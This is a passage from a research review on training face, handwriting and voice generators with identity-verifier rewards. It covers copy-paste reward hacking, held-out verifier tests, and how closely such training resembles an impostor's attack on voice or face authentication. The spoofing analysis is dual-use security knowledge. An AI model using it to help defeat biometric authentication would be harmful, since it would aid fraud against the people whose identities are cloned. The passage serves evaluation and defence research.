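Further ordinary training of UNO on the same data raised similarity with several subjects to only 33.9, which the researchers attribute partly to faces contributing little to the ordinary training loss. An identity reward without the matching step raised similarity to 65.2, but separation to only 65.3. So the reward itself produced most of the gain in similarity, while the matching step produced most of the gain in separation.

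*Ar2Can* (Borse, Pham and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) uses one model to plan where each person should appear and another to draw the picture. The researchers trained the second model with GRPO, so the reward can include a measure that has no gradient, such as whether the picture shows the right number of people. The reward also includes ArcFace similarity, picture quality and pose.

On *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), a benchmark with up to five people per picture, the average similarity score rose from 14.5 to 68.2 out of 100. Some of the same researchers created the benchmark, and it also measures likeness with ArcFace, so this gain is not a held-out result. However, in a comparison with two other generators, 25 evaluators preferred Ar2Can's pictures for 88% of the prompts.

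### Copying the photograph instead of depicting the person

A generator could get a perfect similarity score by reproducing the reference photograph, even if the user asked for a different expression or a side view. Researchers call this copy-paste. It is reward hacking when an identity reward causes it, but it also occurs without one. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes it mainly to training that uses the same picture as both reference and target.

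The researchers built a test that separates likeness to a person from likeness to a particular photograph. Each of its 435 cases contains a reference photograph of each person, a different real photograph of the same people, and a text describing that second photograph. The researchers give the generator the references and the text, then compare its output with the references and the second photograph, averaging the scores of three verifiers, ArcFace, FaceNet and AdaFace. In one-person cases, the two real photographs have an average similarity of only 0.521 because pose, makeup and lighting differ.

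The copying score uses the angles between embeddings:

$$M_{CP}=\frac{\theta_{gt}-\theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

Here *θ*<sub>gt</sub> is the angle between the generated face and the second photograph, *θ*<sub>gr</sub> is the angle between the generated face and the reference, and *θ*<sub>tr</sub> is the angle between the two photographs. The score is 1 for an exact copy of the reference, 0 for a face equally close to both photographs, and −1 for an exact match with the second photograph. The table gives results for pictures of one person.

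| Generator | Similarity to the reference | Similarity to the second photograph | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |

UMO has the highest copying score of the generators in this test. Its faces are much closer to the reference than a second real photograph of the person would be. They are also closer to the second photograph than the faces from either of the original generators, but this gain is smaller. Similarity to the second photograph rises by 0.15 over UNO or 0.09 over OmniGen2, while similarity to the reference rises by 0.30 or 0.26. Xu and colleagues do not state which of UMO's two versions they used.

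Borse and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own test of UMO, for which they name OmniGen2 as the base model. Similarity to the reference photograph rose from 28.8 to 47.5 out of 100, and similarity to another photograph of the same person rose from 22.2 to 32.0. Across the two tests, roughly a third to a half of the gain remained when the generated images were compared with a different photograph. UMO's training improves likeness to the person, but scores against the reference photograph alone considerably overstate the improvement.

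The video experiments show that a higher similarity score can accompany a worse result. Shen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can analyse video, judge whether each face stayed unnaturally rigid. They compared the full method with versions that each lacked one of its two safeguards.

| Version of the larger Wan model | ArcFace similarity | Share of videos with a rigid face |
|---|---|---|
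| Original | 0.578 | 7% |
| Full IPRO method | 0.694 | 10% |
| Without the collection of real faces | 0.739 | 52% |
| Without the penalty for moving away from the original model | 0.754 | 58% |

A developer who looked only at similarity would have chosen the last version. Other automatic scores can mislead in the same way. *AnyID* (2026) compares video generators and attributes SkyReels-A2's subject-consistency score, the best in the comparison, to copying.

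One way to reduce copying is to train with a different photograph of the person as the target. Xu and colleagues did this for half of their examples in one stage of training. In an experiment on pictures of two people, this stage reduced the copying score from 0.239 to 0.161, while similarity to the second photograph stayed at about 0.41. Their WithAnyone model also uses ArcFace in its training loss, so a generator can learn from a verifier without copying as heavily as UMO does. When ten people ranked pictures by how much they looked copied, their rankings agreed moderately with the copying score (correlation 0.44).

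A small change in how the program looks for faces can also matter. Borse and colleagues first cropped the picture exactly where the plan had placed each person. The generator learned to paste the reference faces there, often at an unnatural size. Similarity rose from 14.5 to 55.2, but the share of pictures with the right number of people fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, and picture quality declined. They then let the detector find the faces and matched each one to the nearest planned position. Similarity rose to 60.3, that share recovered to 80.1%, and quality exceeded its original level. The final version, which also began training with smaller groups, reached a similarity of 68.2.

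Two papers from 2026 also try to stop generators from copying the reference image. *MoCha* replaces a character in an existing video and, like IPRO, uses ArcFace similarity as a reward. To prevent pasting, it adds a loss that compares the output with the real video pixel by pixel. *DivRL* rewards identity separately from structure, so that a generator can preserve a subject without reproducing the layout of the reference image.

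Variety matters even more when the pictures will be used to train recognition systems. *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) compares each generated picture with the centre of a person's stored embeddings instead of with a single photograph. Two further rewards encourage the generator to cover the variation in the real data and produce diverse pictures.

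Some developers no longer use a face verifier for the reward. For videos with several subjects, *DreamVideo-Omni* (2026) trains its own reward model on people's yes-or-no judgements of whether a video matches the reference. In *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 breaks each image request into questions before training, and another model's answers to them for each candidate image determine the reward. Such rewards can reflect clothing and other features that ArcFace mostly ignores. They are also less like an impostor's objective, because they do not directly target a face verifier's score.

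### Would a recognition system accept these faces?

Two image generators with the same average similarity score can differ in how many of their faces a recognition system would accept. Suppose one generator always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.45 half the time and 0.75 the other half. Both average 0.60, but at a threshold of 0.65 the system would accept none of the first generator's faces and half of the second's.

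The papers on ID-Aligner, IPRO, UMO and Ar2Can all report average likeness, not the share of faces above an operational threshold. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports averages, for other generators. It presents a way to alter photographs so that generators cannot reproduce the person. For comparison, the researchers gave unaltered photographs of 50 people to seven generators, none of which they describe as reward-trained. Average similarity to the original photographs, across ArcFace, FaceNet and VGG-Face, ranged from 0.327 for PhotoMaker to 0.675 for InfiniteID. These averages cannot be converted into acceptance rates, because they combine three verifiers, each of which needs its own threshold.

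Xu and colleagues did use a threshold, but to label faces in group photographs automatically. They labelled a face when its ArcFace similarity to a known celebrity exceeded 0.4 (their appendix says 0.5). A mistake puts a wrong name in a dataset, so the threshold does not have to meet a bank's limit on false acceptances.

Their similarity scores for the second photograph are more relevant to authentication, because the picture a system stores at enrolment often differs from the one given to the generator. UMO's faces average 0.458 on this measure, not far below the 0.521 for two real photographs of the same person. But the real photographs come from the web and vary widely, while authentication systems often ask for a well-lit frontal view. Genuine users would probably score higher on those systems, so the gap could be larger.

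## Writer-recognition models in handwriting generation

Handwriting generators turn typed text into images of handwriting in a given person's style, often from one to five sample words. Developers mainly want them to produce training data for software that reads handwriting. Like developers of voice and face generators, they use recognition models in training, but in a different way.

### Identification and verification

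Writer identification means finding which of several known people wrote a sample, and writer verification means checking whether one particular person wrote it. For identification, a classifier gives a probability for every writer on a fixed list, while a retrieval system turns the sample into an embedding and ranks the known writers by how close their embeddings are to it. Researchers report how often the right writer ranks first or in the top five for identification, and usually the equal error rate (EER) for verification. *Advancing Offline Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), a review, reports that one system for Arabic handwriting ranked the right writer first 90.0% of the time and had an EER of 2.1%.

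Success at identification does not guarantee success at verification, or vice versa. Suppose a forged note resembles Anna's handwriting only slightly, but more than it resembles the handwriting of any of 160 other people. An identification system would name Anna, while a verification system with a strict threshold would reject the note.

Both questions come up in forensic work. Best Lawyers' *Handwriting expertise* (2026) lists contracts whose signature the accused denies, disputed wills, anonymous threats and fraudulent cheques. Historians use automatic identification to study old manuscripts, but in forensics people still make the comparisons. An FBI-funded study described in Scientific American tested 86 examiners, most of them government employees, on 100 comparisons. *The Use of AI in Forensic Document Examination*, from ASQDE, a society of document examiners, expresses hope that AI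 could assist them but adds, "That time has not yet arrived".

### A writer classifier as a training loss

Many handwriting generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. This training makes the handwriting look realistic but doesn't make it match a particular person's, so developers often add a writer classifier.

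Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *SpiS-GAN*, first train the classifier *W* on real words labelled by writer and then freeze it. An encoder *E* extracts the style from a sample *x* by writer *w*, and the generator *G* writes a new text *ỹ* in that style. The generator's training includes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_W^G=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\big(w\mid W(G(\tilde y,E(x)))\big)\right]$$

The loss is small when the classifier gives the right writer a high probability. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. This is a differentiable loss, not a reinforcement-learning reward. Unlike an identity reward, it measures whether a sample looks more like *w*'s writing than that of the other people on the list, which can be true of a poor likeness.

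The classifier's list of writers contains only the 339 in the training data, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might not generalise to anyone else. It has no output for a new writer, so it cannot check whether generated handwriting resembles that person's.

In the main results, SpiS-GAN scored 4.37 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, and the next-best system scored 6.73 (lower is better). This metric measures overall realism, not whether a recogniser would attribute each word to the right person, so these results do not settle how closely the generated handwriting resembles each writer's own.

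### A style encoder instead of a judge

Writer classifiers are harder to use with diffusion models, which refine noise into an image. These models predict noise at each training step, so there is no finished word to classify. *DiffusionPen* (Nikolaidou, Retsinas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a recognition model to describe the style the generator should produce rather than to judge its output.

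They train this style encoder first, partly with a triplet loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{triplet}=\max(0,\;\delta_+-\delta_-+\alpha)$$

Here *δ*<sub>+</sub> is the distance between the embeddings of two samples by the same writer, *δ*<sub>−</sub> is the distance to a sample by someone else, and *α* is a margin. For example, if *α* is 0.5, *δ*<sub>+</sub> is 0.9 and *δ*<sub>−</sub> is 1.1, the loss is 0.3. If training changes the distances to 0.6 and 1.4, the loss falls to zero because *δ*<sub>−</sub> now exceeds *δ*<sub>+</sub> by more than the margin. A second loss trains the encoder to identify the writer of a sample.

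DiffusionPen freezes its trained encoder, averages the encoder's embeddings of five sample words and gives the average to its generator. JD.com's speech generator uses a CAM++ embedding in a similar way. DiffusionPen's generator learns only to predict noise, and no model scores how closely its output matches the writer's handwriting during training.

To test the likeness, Nikolaidou and colleagues trained a separate recogniser with a different architecture on real handwriting. It identified the correct writer for 92.3% of real words and 70.3% of words generated by DiffusionPen. It did so for only 3.3% of words from GANwriting and 2.1% from SmartPatch, two older GANs that were trained alongside a writer-identification network. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate that network's effect, but training with one does not guarantee a likeness that another recogniser will detect.

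### No verifier reward so far

No published handwriting generator appears to use a writer verifier as a reward the way voice-cloning systems use speaker verifiers. *What is the Reward for Handwriting?* (2020) found few handwriting generators that used reinforcement learning. It describes one whose reward combined similarity to a reference sample with an estimate of the strain on the writer's shoulder and elbow.

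The nearest equivalent is for prose. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) rewards a language model when its stories resemble a chosen author's. A text-similarity model scores the resemblance, and this score is used directly in the GRPO reward, alongside measures of content and completeness. The method is similar in structure to the voice loop, but it concerns an author's choice of words rather than the movement of a pen.

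Other developers don't use a writer model. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) uses a language model to plan the strokes, without training on particular handwriting styles. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues, 2026) relies on human judgement. The generator produced two versions of each character, and the first author chose the better one. Training then made the generator more likely to produce the chosen versions, without a separate reward model.

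Two students used a five-point scale to rate the results for 39 characters in each of four styles, including that of the calligrapher Etsuzan Tawara.

| Handwriting style | Style rating before | Style rating after | Legibility before | Legibility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etsuzan Tawara | 4.31 | 3.87 | 3.96 | 4.08 |
| Brush | 4.12 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 4.55 |
| Marker | 4.03 | 4.12 | 4.49 | 4.73 |
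| Pen | 4.65 | 4.68 | 4.65 | 4.77 |

Legibility rose in every style, but likeness fell in the two most variable ones. This roughly matches the training goal, because the instructions for choosing between versions ranked a clean, legible character above faithful style. Kuwata and colleagues also attribute the drop in likeness to the complexity of brush writing and, for Tawara's style, to having only 30 usable comparisons. With only two raters, the small changes for marker and pen mean little.

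### Would a recogniser name the right writer?

An early test shows that generated handwriting can look real without being a good imitation of a particular writer. *Spatio-Temporal Handwriting Imitation* (Mayr, Stumpf and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that imitates a person's handwriting from a single line. When 59 people judged whether words were real or generated, they were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they saw a line by one writer and had to choose between a real word by that person and an imitation, they were right 76.8% of the time.

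The imitations also did poorly in an automatic test with 27 writers. For each writer, Mayr and colleagues compared a real paragraph with an imitation and with real paragraphs by the other 26 writers. The imitation was closer to the writer's real paragraph than any of the other writers' paragraphs in only 25.9% of cases. That fell to 14.8% when the imitation used text from outside the dataset.

Newer generators do better, but not nearly as well as the real writer. In *InkShield*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a way to protect handwriting samples by making faint changes to the ink before people share them. As a baseline, they measured how well generators imitate unprotected samples for 161 writers, using words absent from the generators' training data. Two recognisers trained on real handwriting by the same 161 people ranked the writers by similarity to each generated word. The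 table averages the two recognisers' results.

| Words | Right writer first | Right writer in top five | First, with protection | Top five, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real handwriting | 72.5% | 88.5% | – | – |
| One-DM | 11.9% | 36.5% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| CONSTANT | 6.1% | 23.3% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| DiffusionPen | 6.0% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Random ranking | 0.6% | 3.1% | – | – |

One-DM, the most successful generator, needs only one sample word. Its output reached first place about 19 times as often as expected by chance, but only a sixth as often as real handwriting. The protection worked best against One-DM because Xiong and colleagues had used that generator to design it. Reduced legibility alone does not explain the protection's effect, since a text recogniser misread 17.4% of characters with it and 15.5% without it.

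DiffusionPen's 6.0% here is far below the 70.3% in its developers' own test. The two tests used different recognisers and different groups of writers. Nikolaidou and colleagues tested imitations of people in the generator's training data, while Xiong and colleagues tested imitations of people outside it. Problems in the published code could also explain part of the gap. In a student project, *Open-Set Personalized Handwriting Generation with DiffusionPen*, Pandey had to repair the public release before it worked properly for new writers.

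Even for writers seen in training, the result depends heavily on which features the recogniser uses. Yazbeck, Peer and Fischer (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification*, trained DiffusionPen and a recogniser on the same 310 writers. On pure black-and-white images, the recogniser identified the correct writer for 82.9% of real words and 78.2% of generated ones. On grayscale images, it did so for 94.3% of real words but only 9.2% of generated ones. Yazbeck and colleagues suggest that the grayscale recogniser relies partly on ink and pen, which the generator does not reproduce. If so, some of its accuracy on real words comes from recognising the pen rather than the handwriting.

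Adding the generated words to the real training data also raised the black-and-white recogniser's accuracy from 82.9% to about 84%, but it did not help the grayscale one.

### Why the spoofing concern is weakest here

The evidence for handwriting comes from few people. IAM, the dataset used for SpiS-GAN, DiffusionPen and InkShield, has 500 writers, and Yazbeck and colleagues' main test dataset has 310. Ahmed and Imtiaz's voice tests were far larger. Ranking a fake among 161 writers gives little idea of how often a verifier would accept such fakes at the strict thresholds that authentication requires.

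The training signal in handwriting generation is also less useful to an impostor than a speaker verifier's. A speaker verifier can score people outside its training data, so a generator can learn from it how to match new people. SpiS-GAN's classifier covers only the writers it was trained on, and DiffusionPen's encoder does not score the generated handwriting.

Few automated systems admit people by their handwriting, so a forgery rarely has to pass a verifier's threshold. The more realistic danger is that a person accepts a forged document. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a recommendation letter in a professor's handwriting, and Nikolaidou and colleagues warn of fraud and identity theft. The recipient of a forged letter may never compare it with a genuine sample, so even a mediocre imitation could succeed.

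If someone questions the document, a forensic examiner may have to decide whether a person wrote it. It is unclear how reliably examiners can do this. OSAC (2026), a forensic standards organisation that NIST administers, lists as a medium-priority research need whether examiners can distinguish machine-generated writing from normal handwriting. A separate entry is titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*.

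### Signatures

Signature verification is closer to voice and face authentication, because it usually checks whether one named person signed. Commercial software already helps with this. A workshop at a symposium of AFDE, an association of document examiners, presents Parascript's products for verifying signatures and detecting altered or counterfeit cheques.

InkShield and DiffusionPen were tested on ordinary handwritten words, so their results do not apply directly to signatures, which may be practised flourishes with few legible letters. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) found that traditional examination was enough to reject GAN-made signatures, mostly because of their poor visual quality. Better generators could improve that quality.

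## Whether the gains carry over to verifiers not used in training

As the handwriting results showed, a recogniser's decision can depend heavily on which features it uses. A generator trained on one verifier's score might therefore learn to produce features that only this verifier responds to. That score would then rise without the voice sounding any more like the person, and scores from other verifiers would not improve. Developers can check for this with a held-out verifier, one not used in training.

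### Alibaba's test with two voice verifiers

Alibaba's *FlowTTS-GRPO*, published in June 2026, contains one of the fullest tests of this kind for voices. The researchers trained two existing speech generators, CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS, with rewards for ERes2Net similarity, word accuracy and estimated sound quality. In CosyVoice 3, a language model turns the text into speech tokens, which largely determine the words, and a second component turns the tokens into sound and adds details such as the timbre of the voice. The researchers trained only this second component. F5-TTS has no language model and converts text directly into sound.

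The clones in the Seed-TTS test were then scored with both ERes2Net and a WavLM-based verifier that was not used in the reward. The last column gives the WavLM-based score for human speech.

| Generator and test | ERes2Net (in the reward) | WavLM-based (held out) | Human speech (WavLM-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, Chinese | 0.830 to 0.859 | 0.777 to 0.804 | 0.755 |
| CosyVoice 3, English | 0.770 to 0.818 | 0.701 to 0.743 | 0.734 |
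| CosyVoice 3, difficult Chinese | 0.808 to 0.844 | 0.757 to 0.792 | – |
| F5-TTS, Chinese | 0.796 to 0.827 | 0.760 to 0.777 | 0.755 |
| F5-TTS, English | 0.753 to 0.790 | 0.677 to 0.705 | 0.734 |
| F5-TTS, difficult Chinese | 0.759 to 0.791 | 0.730 to 0.741 | – |

Every score on the held-out verifier rose. CosyVoice 3 gained almost as much on it as on ERes2Net. F5-TTS gained about half as much on it as on ERes2Net for ordinary Chinese texts and a third as much for difficult ones, so part of its improvement may be specific to ERes2Net.

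These fractions are rough because verifiers spread their scores differently. *CLEAR* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) scored the same three speech generators with two WavLM-based verifiers. The best and worst generators' scores differed by 0.07 on one verifier and 0.008 on the other.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Alibaba lists two WavLM-based scores for F5-TTS without reward training, 0.741 from earlier work and 0.760 from its own run. This 0.019 difference is larger than the 0.017 that F5-TTS gained from the reward. The before-and-after scores are more informative because the same team measured both in the same way.

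The higher similarity came with little loss of word accuracy. In Chinese, the share of wrong characters rose from 1.20% to 1.26% for CosyVoice 3 and fell from 1.81% to 1.55% for F5-TTS.

The researchers used 200 clips from the Seed-TTS test itself to monitor training, and chose the final version of CosyVoice 3 based on word accuracy on these clips. This could slightly inflate the results. But the held-out gains were similar on a separate benchmark, CV3-Eval, where CosyVoice 3's score rose from 0.777 to 0.803 in Chinese and from 0.681 to 0.725 in English.

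CV3-Eval also covers seven languages that were absent from the reward training: Japanese, Korean, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. The held-out score rose in all seven, by 0.030 (Korean) to 0.046 (French), while character errors increased slightly in every language except Korean. The gain in likeness therefore doesn't depend on the sounds of Chinese or English. But CosyVoice 3 had already learned these languages in its ordinary training, so the test doesn't show whether the gain would extend to a language new to the generator.

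Finally, the researchers asked ten native speakers of each language to compare clones from before and after the reward training, using 30 samples per language. The listeners preferred the reward-trained versions overall and for similarity of timbre, but the researchers published the margins only as charts. Because the training also rewarded sound quality, cleaner audio might explain some of the overall preference.

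### Whether the identity reward made the difference

Further training might raise similarity scores even without an identity reward. Alibaba's results include a partial check on this, because they list earlier versions of CosyVoice 3 whose language model the company trained with a different reward. Similarity fell slightly in these versions. For the smaller of the two models, the WavLM-based score fell from 0.780 to 0.774 in Chinese and from 0.718 to 0.695 in English, and the ERes2Net scores also fell.

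Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, describe what that reward contained. A separate network tries to recover the text from the speech tokens, and the reward is the log of the probability it gives to the correct text:

$$R_{ASR}(Y)=\log P_{ASR}(\tilde Y_n=Y_n\mid Y_{1:n-1};\tilde\mu_{1:T})$$

Here *Y* is the text, *Ỹ*<sub>n</sub> is the network's guess at its *n*th unit, and *μ̃* is the speech tokens. Du and colleagues can add rewards for emotion, sound quality and sound events such as laughter, but they describe no speaker-verifier reward. The small fall in similarity is therefore not evidence against identity rewards, though it does show that reward training doesn't automatically raise a voice's similarity score.

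This comparison is a weak control, because the training changed the language model and not the second component, which adds most of the speaker's timbre. A change in the reward can then barely carry over to the finished speech, as Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) show in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*. As an experiment, they trained the language model of CosyVoice 2, the previous version, to produce speech with a poor quality rating of 2. The reward model's rating of the speech tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate model's rating of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77, because the second component had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the noise.

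*RAWD-TTS* (Maslov, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same generator, OmniVoice, with different rewards. It also reversed the two verifiers' roles, using a WavLM-based one in the reward and holding out ERes2Net. The test used 500 Russian prompts.

| Additional training | WavLM-based (in the reward) | ERes2Net (held out) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.704 | 3.18% |
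| Rewarded for word accuracy | 0.705 | 0.688 | 2.35% |
| Rewarded for speaker similarity | 0.763 | 0.734 | 3.34% |
| Rewarded for both | 0.748 | 0.724 | 2.42% |
| Ordinary training on real recordings | 0.765 | 0.726 | 2.94% |

Rewarding only word accuracy lowered similarity on both verifiers, and rewarding only similarity raised it by 0.030 on both. The similarity reward clearly caused this difference. But Maslov and colleagues trained each version only once, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

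The last row shows that ordinary training on transcribed recordings raised the held-out score by 0.022, about as much as the combined reward did. No verifier guided this training, though Maslov and colleagues used the reward scores to choose which version to keep. Restricting the use of verifiers as rewards would therefore not prevent likeness gains of this size.

Tencent's F5R-TTS also improved on a held-out verifier. When Sun and colleagues repeated that test with noisy reference recordings, its score rose from 0.684 to 0.726, almost the same gain as on the ordinary Chinese texts.

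Many other published scores don't show whether the gains carry over to verifiers not used in training. *TTS-1 Technical Report* and *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* use rewards from the same kind of verifier as the Seed-TTS test, so a higher score on that test would not be an independent check on either generator.

### Clones that score higher than human speech

In Alibaba's results, some clones score higher than human speech. On the held-out verifier, human speech scores 0.755 in Chinese and 0.734 in English, while CosyVoice 3 scores 0.804 and 0.743 after reward training. The human figures presumably come from comparing each reference with another genuine recording of the same speaker, although the researchers do not say so explicitly.

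In Chinese, both generators already scored above human speech before the reward training. In English, the training raised CosyVoice 3 from below the human score to slightly above it, while F5-TTS remained below.

A clone cannot be more like a person than that person is, so the score must also reflect something other than identity. This is probably because a generator copies the particular recording it receives, including the speaker's mood, the microphone and the room, all of which may differ in a second genuine recording. Carbonneau and colleagues showed that verifiers respond to such differences. When they used a simple filter to change the balance of high and low frequencies in a recording, the EER between the original and filtered versions fell from the expected 50% to as low as 32% for a WavLM-based verifier and 1% for an older one, GE2E. Adjusting the filtered recordings to match the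 originals' frequency balance mostly restored the EER.

Another result from CosyVoice 3 shows the same problem. Du and colleagues passed human speech through a vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave in many speech generators. The speech's similarity score fell from 0.755 to 0.720 in Chinese and from 0.734 to 0.700 in English, although the speaker was the same. These drops are about as large as many of the gains from reward training.

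The WithAnyone study also compared each generated face with a second photograph of the person. Alibaba's researchers compared each clone only with its reference recording, so their results do not show how much of the gain would remain against another recording of the same person. Testing against another recording would be closer to authentication, where the impostor's sample and the stored reference usually come from different occasions.

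People can also judge a clone to be more similar to the reference speaker than a genuine recording is. In a listening test by Wu and colleagues, raters gave genuine recordings 3.68 out of 5 for similarity to the reference speaker, compared with 4.03 for F5-TTS and 4.02 for CLEAR, the team's own generator. A WavLM-based verifier scored genuine recordings highest, at 0.69, compared with 0.66 for F5-TTS and 0.59 for CLEAR.

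A clone can still make it harder to judge who is speaking. In a pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), listeners judged speaker identity correctly for 91.7% of pairs of natural clips, compared with 85.1% of pairs with one natural and one synthetic clip.

### What voice embeddings capture

Two verifiers may both accept a cloned voice because it resembles the person's, or because both fail to detect the same differences. The verifiers that Carbonneau and colleagues tested had much the same gaps. They captured average pitch and timbre but largely missed speaking habits such as rhythm.

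Timbre is what makes two voices sound different when they say the same words at the same pitch. One may be brighter or breathier, for example. It depends largely on anatomy, such as the size and shape of the vocal tract. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute the missing habits to the verifier's purpose. A verifier needs only the features that most easily tell people apart, whereas a convincing imitation should include every feature by which people recognise the speaker.

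The missing habits distinguish people. Carbonneau and colleagues measured rhythm by comparing how long speakers hold different types of sound. The average distance was 2.15 between two sets of recordings by the same person, but 18.40 between different people who spoke at nearly the same speed. Neither Alibaba's researchers nor Maslov and colleagues report measuring rhythm, so their gains may be mostly in timbre and pitch.

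*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier's equal error rate (EER), a measure of its accuracy, had almost no relationship to how well it agreed with human listeners (correlation +0.07). Chen, Dong and colleagues trained five kinds of verifier with seven training objectives each. They then compared the similarity scores of these 35 versions with human ratings of how alike two different speakers sound, using 16,905 pairs of recordings. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the verifier and the listeners put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

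The training objective mattered much more. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN had the same EER of 1.47%, but agreement with listeners was 0.11 for the version trained to assign recordings to a fixed list of speakers and 0.41 for the version trained to match each recording with the average of the same speaker's other recordings.

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the number of directions in which a verifier spreads out its speakers' embeddings. They measure this as

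$$d_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where *λ*<sub>i</sub> is how much the speakers vary along direction *i*. If they vary equally along four directions, the result is 4. If the variation is 3 along one direction and 1 along another, the result is 16 divided by 10, or 1.6. Verifiers with lower values agreed much better with listeners (correlation −0.95), which fits earlier findings that people judge voices along only a few dimensions.

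The researchers then forced some verifiers to use fewer directions. Shortening one version of ECAPA-TDNN's embeddings from 192 numbers to 3 raised its agreement with listeners from 0.08 to 0.74, but also raised its EER from 1.62% to 20.48%. People have a similar error rate, 17.7%, when judging whether two recordings in the same collection come from one speaker.

These ratings compare real people with one another, not clones with their originals, but they still suggest caution about small gains in similarity. A rise of a few hundredths is a fine distinction, and common verifiers do not make those as listeners do. Alibaba's small listening test is therefore better evidence of an audible improvement than the held-out score.

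### Reward hacking and the benefit to an impostor

Alibaba's researchers interpret the rise on the WavLM-based verifier as evidence that their training did not "hack" the reward. The rise rules out the narrowest form of reward hacking, in which only the training verifier's score rises. The two verifiers also differ enough to make the test meaningful. In Maslov and colleagues' Russian test, CosyVoice 3 and another generator, Qwen3-TTS, had almost the same WavLM-based score (0.738 and 0.734), but their ERes2Net scores were far apart (0.770 and 0.701).

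However, both scores could rise because the verifiers share a weakness, such as sensitivity to recording conditions. Maslov and colleagues report a similar result but are more cautious about it than Alibaba's researchers are about theirs, writing that automatic scores do not establish "freedom from reward exploitation".

If several verifiers give a clone a higher score, an impostor could benefit even if listeners noticed no difference. In the held-out results, scores also rose on verifiers not used in the reward, so an operator probably gains little protection just by using a different verifier. These results are average similarity scores, not acceptance rates, so they don't show how many more clones a system would accept.

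The source of the gain also affects security. Better timbre and pitch should still help when the bank's stored reference and the impostor's sample are different recordings. Copying the sample's background noise would help much less, because the stored reference has its own background.

The findings may also depend on the training method, since a differentiable loss could make a verifier's weaknesses easier to exploit. *RRPO* (2025) describes this as a critical vulnerability when the differentiable reward is an emotion recogniser. But the video method IPRO trained on ArcFace's gradient, and its gain carried over almost fully to a second face verifier.

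All the held-out voice tests described here used openly available research models. None included a commercial authentication system, which might have been trained on different data and might have to handle compressed telephone audio.

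## How far this training resembles a deliberate attack

An identity reward can raise a clone's score even with verifiers the developer never used, so one might call it adversarial training against authentication. Whether that description fits depends on how developers' goals compare with impersonators', how each would train a generator, and how much the reward adds to what cloning can already do.

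### The two objectives

ByteDance's SwanVoice has one of the simplest published rewards. Li and colleagues average a pronunciation score and a similarity score:

$$r=\frac{1}{2}\left(e^{-WER}+\cos\big(f(\hat x),f(x^{ref})\big)\right)$$

Here *x̂* is the generated speech, *x*<sup>ref</sup> is the reference recording and *f* is the verifier's network, which stays fixed. *WER* is the error rate for speech sounds and tones, so the first term is 1 for perfect pronunciation and falls as errors increase. A version with an error rate of 10% and a similarity score of 0.70 gets a reward of about 0.80.

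An impersonator wants an authentication system to accept the speech. The verifier accepts it if

$$\cos\big(g(\hat x),g(x^{enr})\big)>\tau$$

where *g* is the operator's verifier, *x*<sup>enr</sup> is the recording the customer made at enrolment and *τ* is the threshold. If the operator also uses a spoof detector and a liveness check, the speech has to pass those too.

Both objectives contain the cosine between the embeddings of the generated speech and the person's genuine speech, but they differ in most other respects.

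| | Developer | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | As high as possible | Above the threshold |
| Verifier | One the developer chose | The operator's, usually out of reach |
| Genuine recording | The reference given to the generator | The one stored at enrolment |
| Person | Anyone a user might clone | One particular customer |
| Words | Must match the text | Must match any phrase the system requests |
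| Spoof detector | Not in the reward | Must accept the speech, if the operator uses one |
| Weaknesses in the verifier | Make the score misleading | Help as much as a real likeness |

This training and a deliberate attack also both aim for word accuracy. Some systems ask the caller to say a randomly chosen phrase, so that an old recording of the customer is useless. But a speech generator can say any phrase, as De Leon, Pucher and Yamagishi point out in *Evaluation of the Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Synthetic Speech*. Training a generator to pronounce texts correctly therefore also helps it pass this check.

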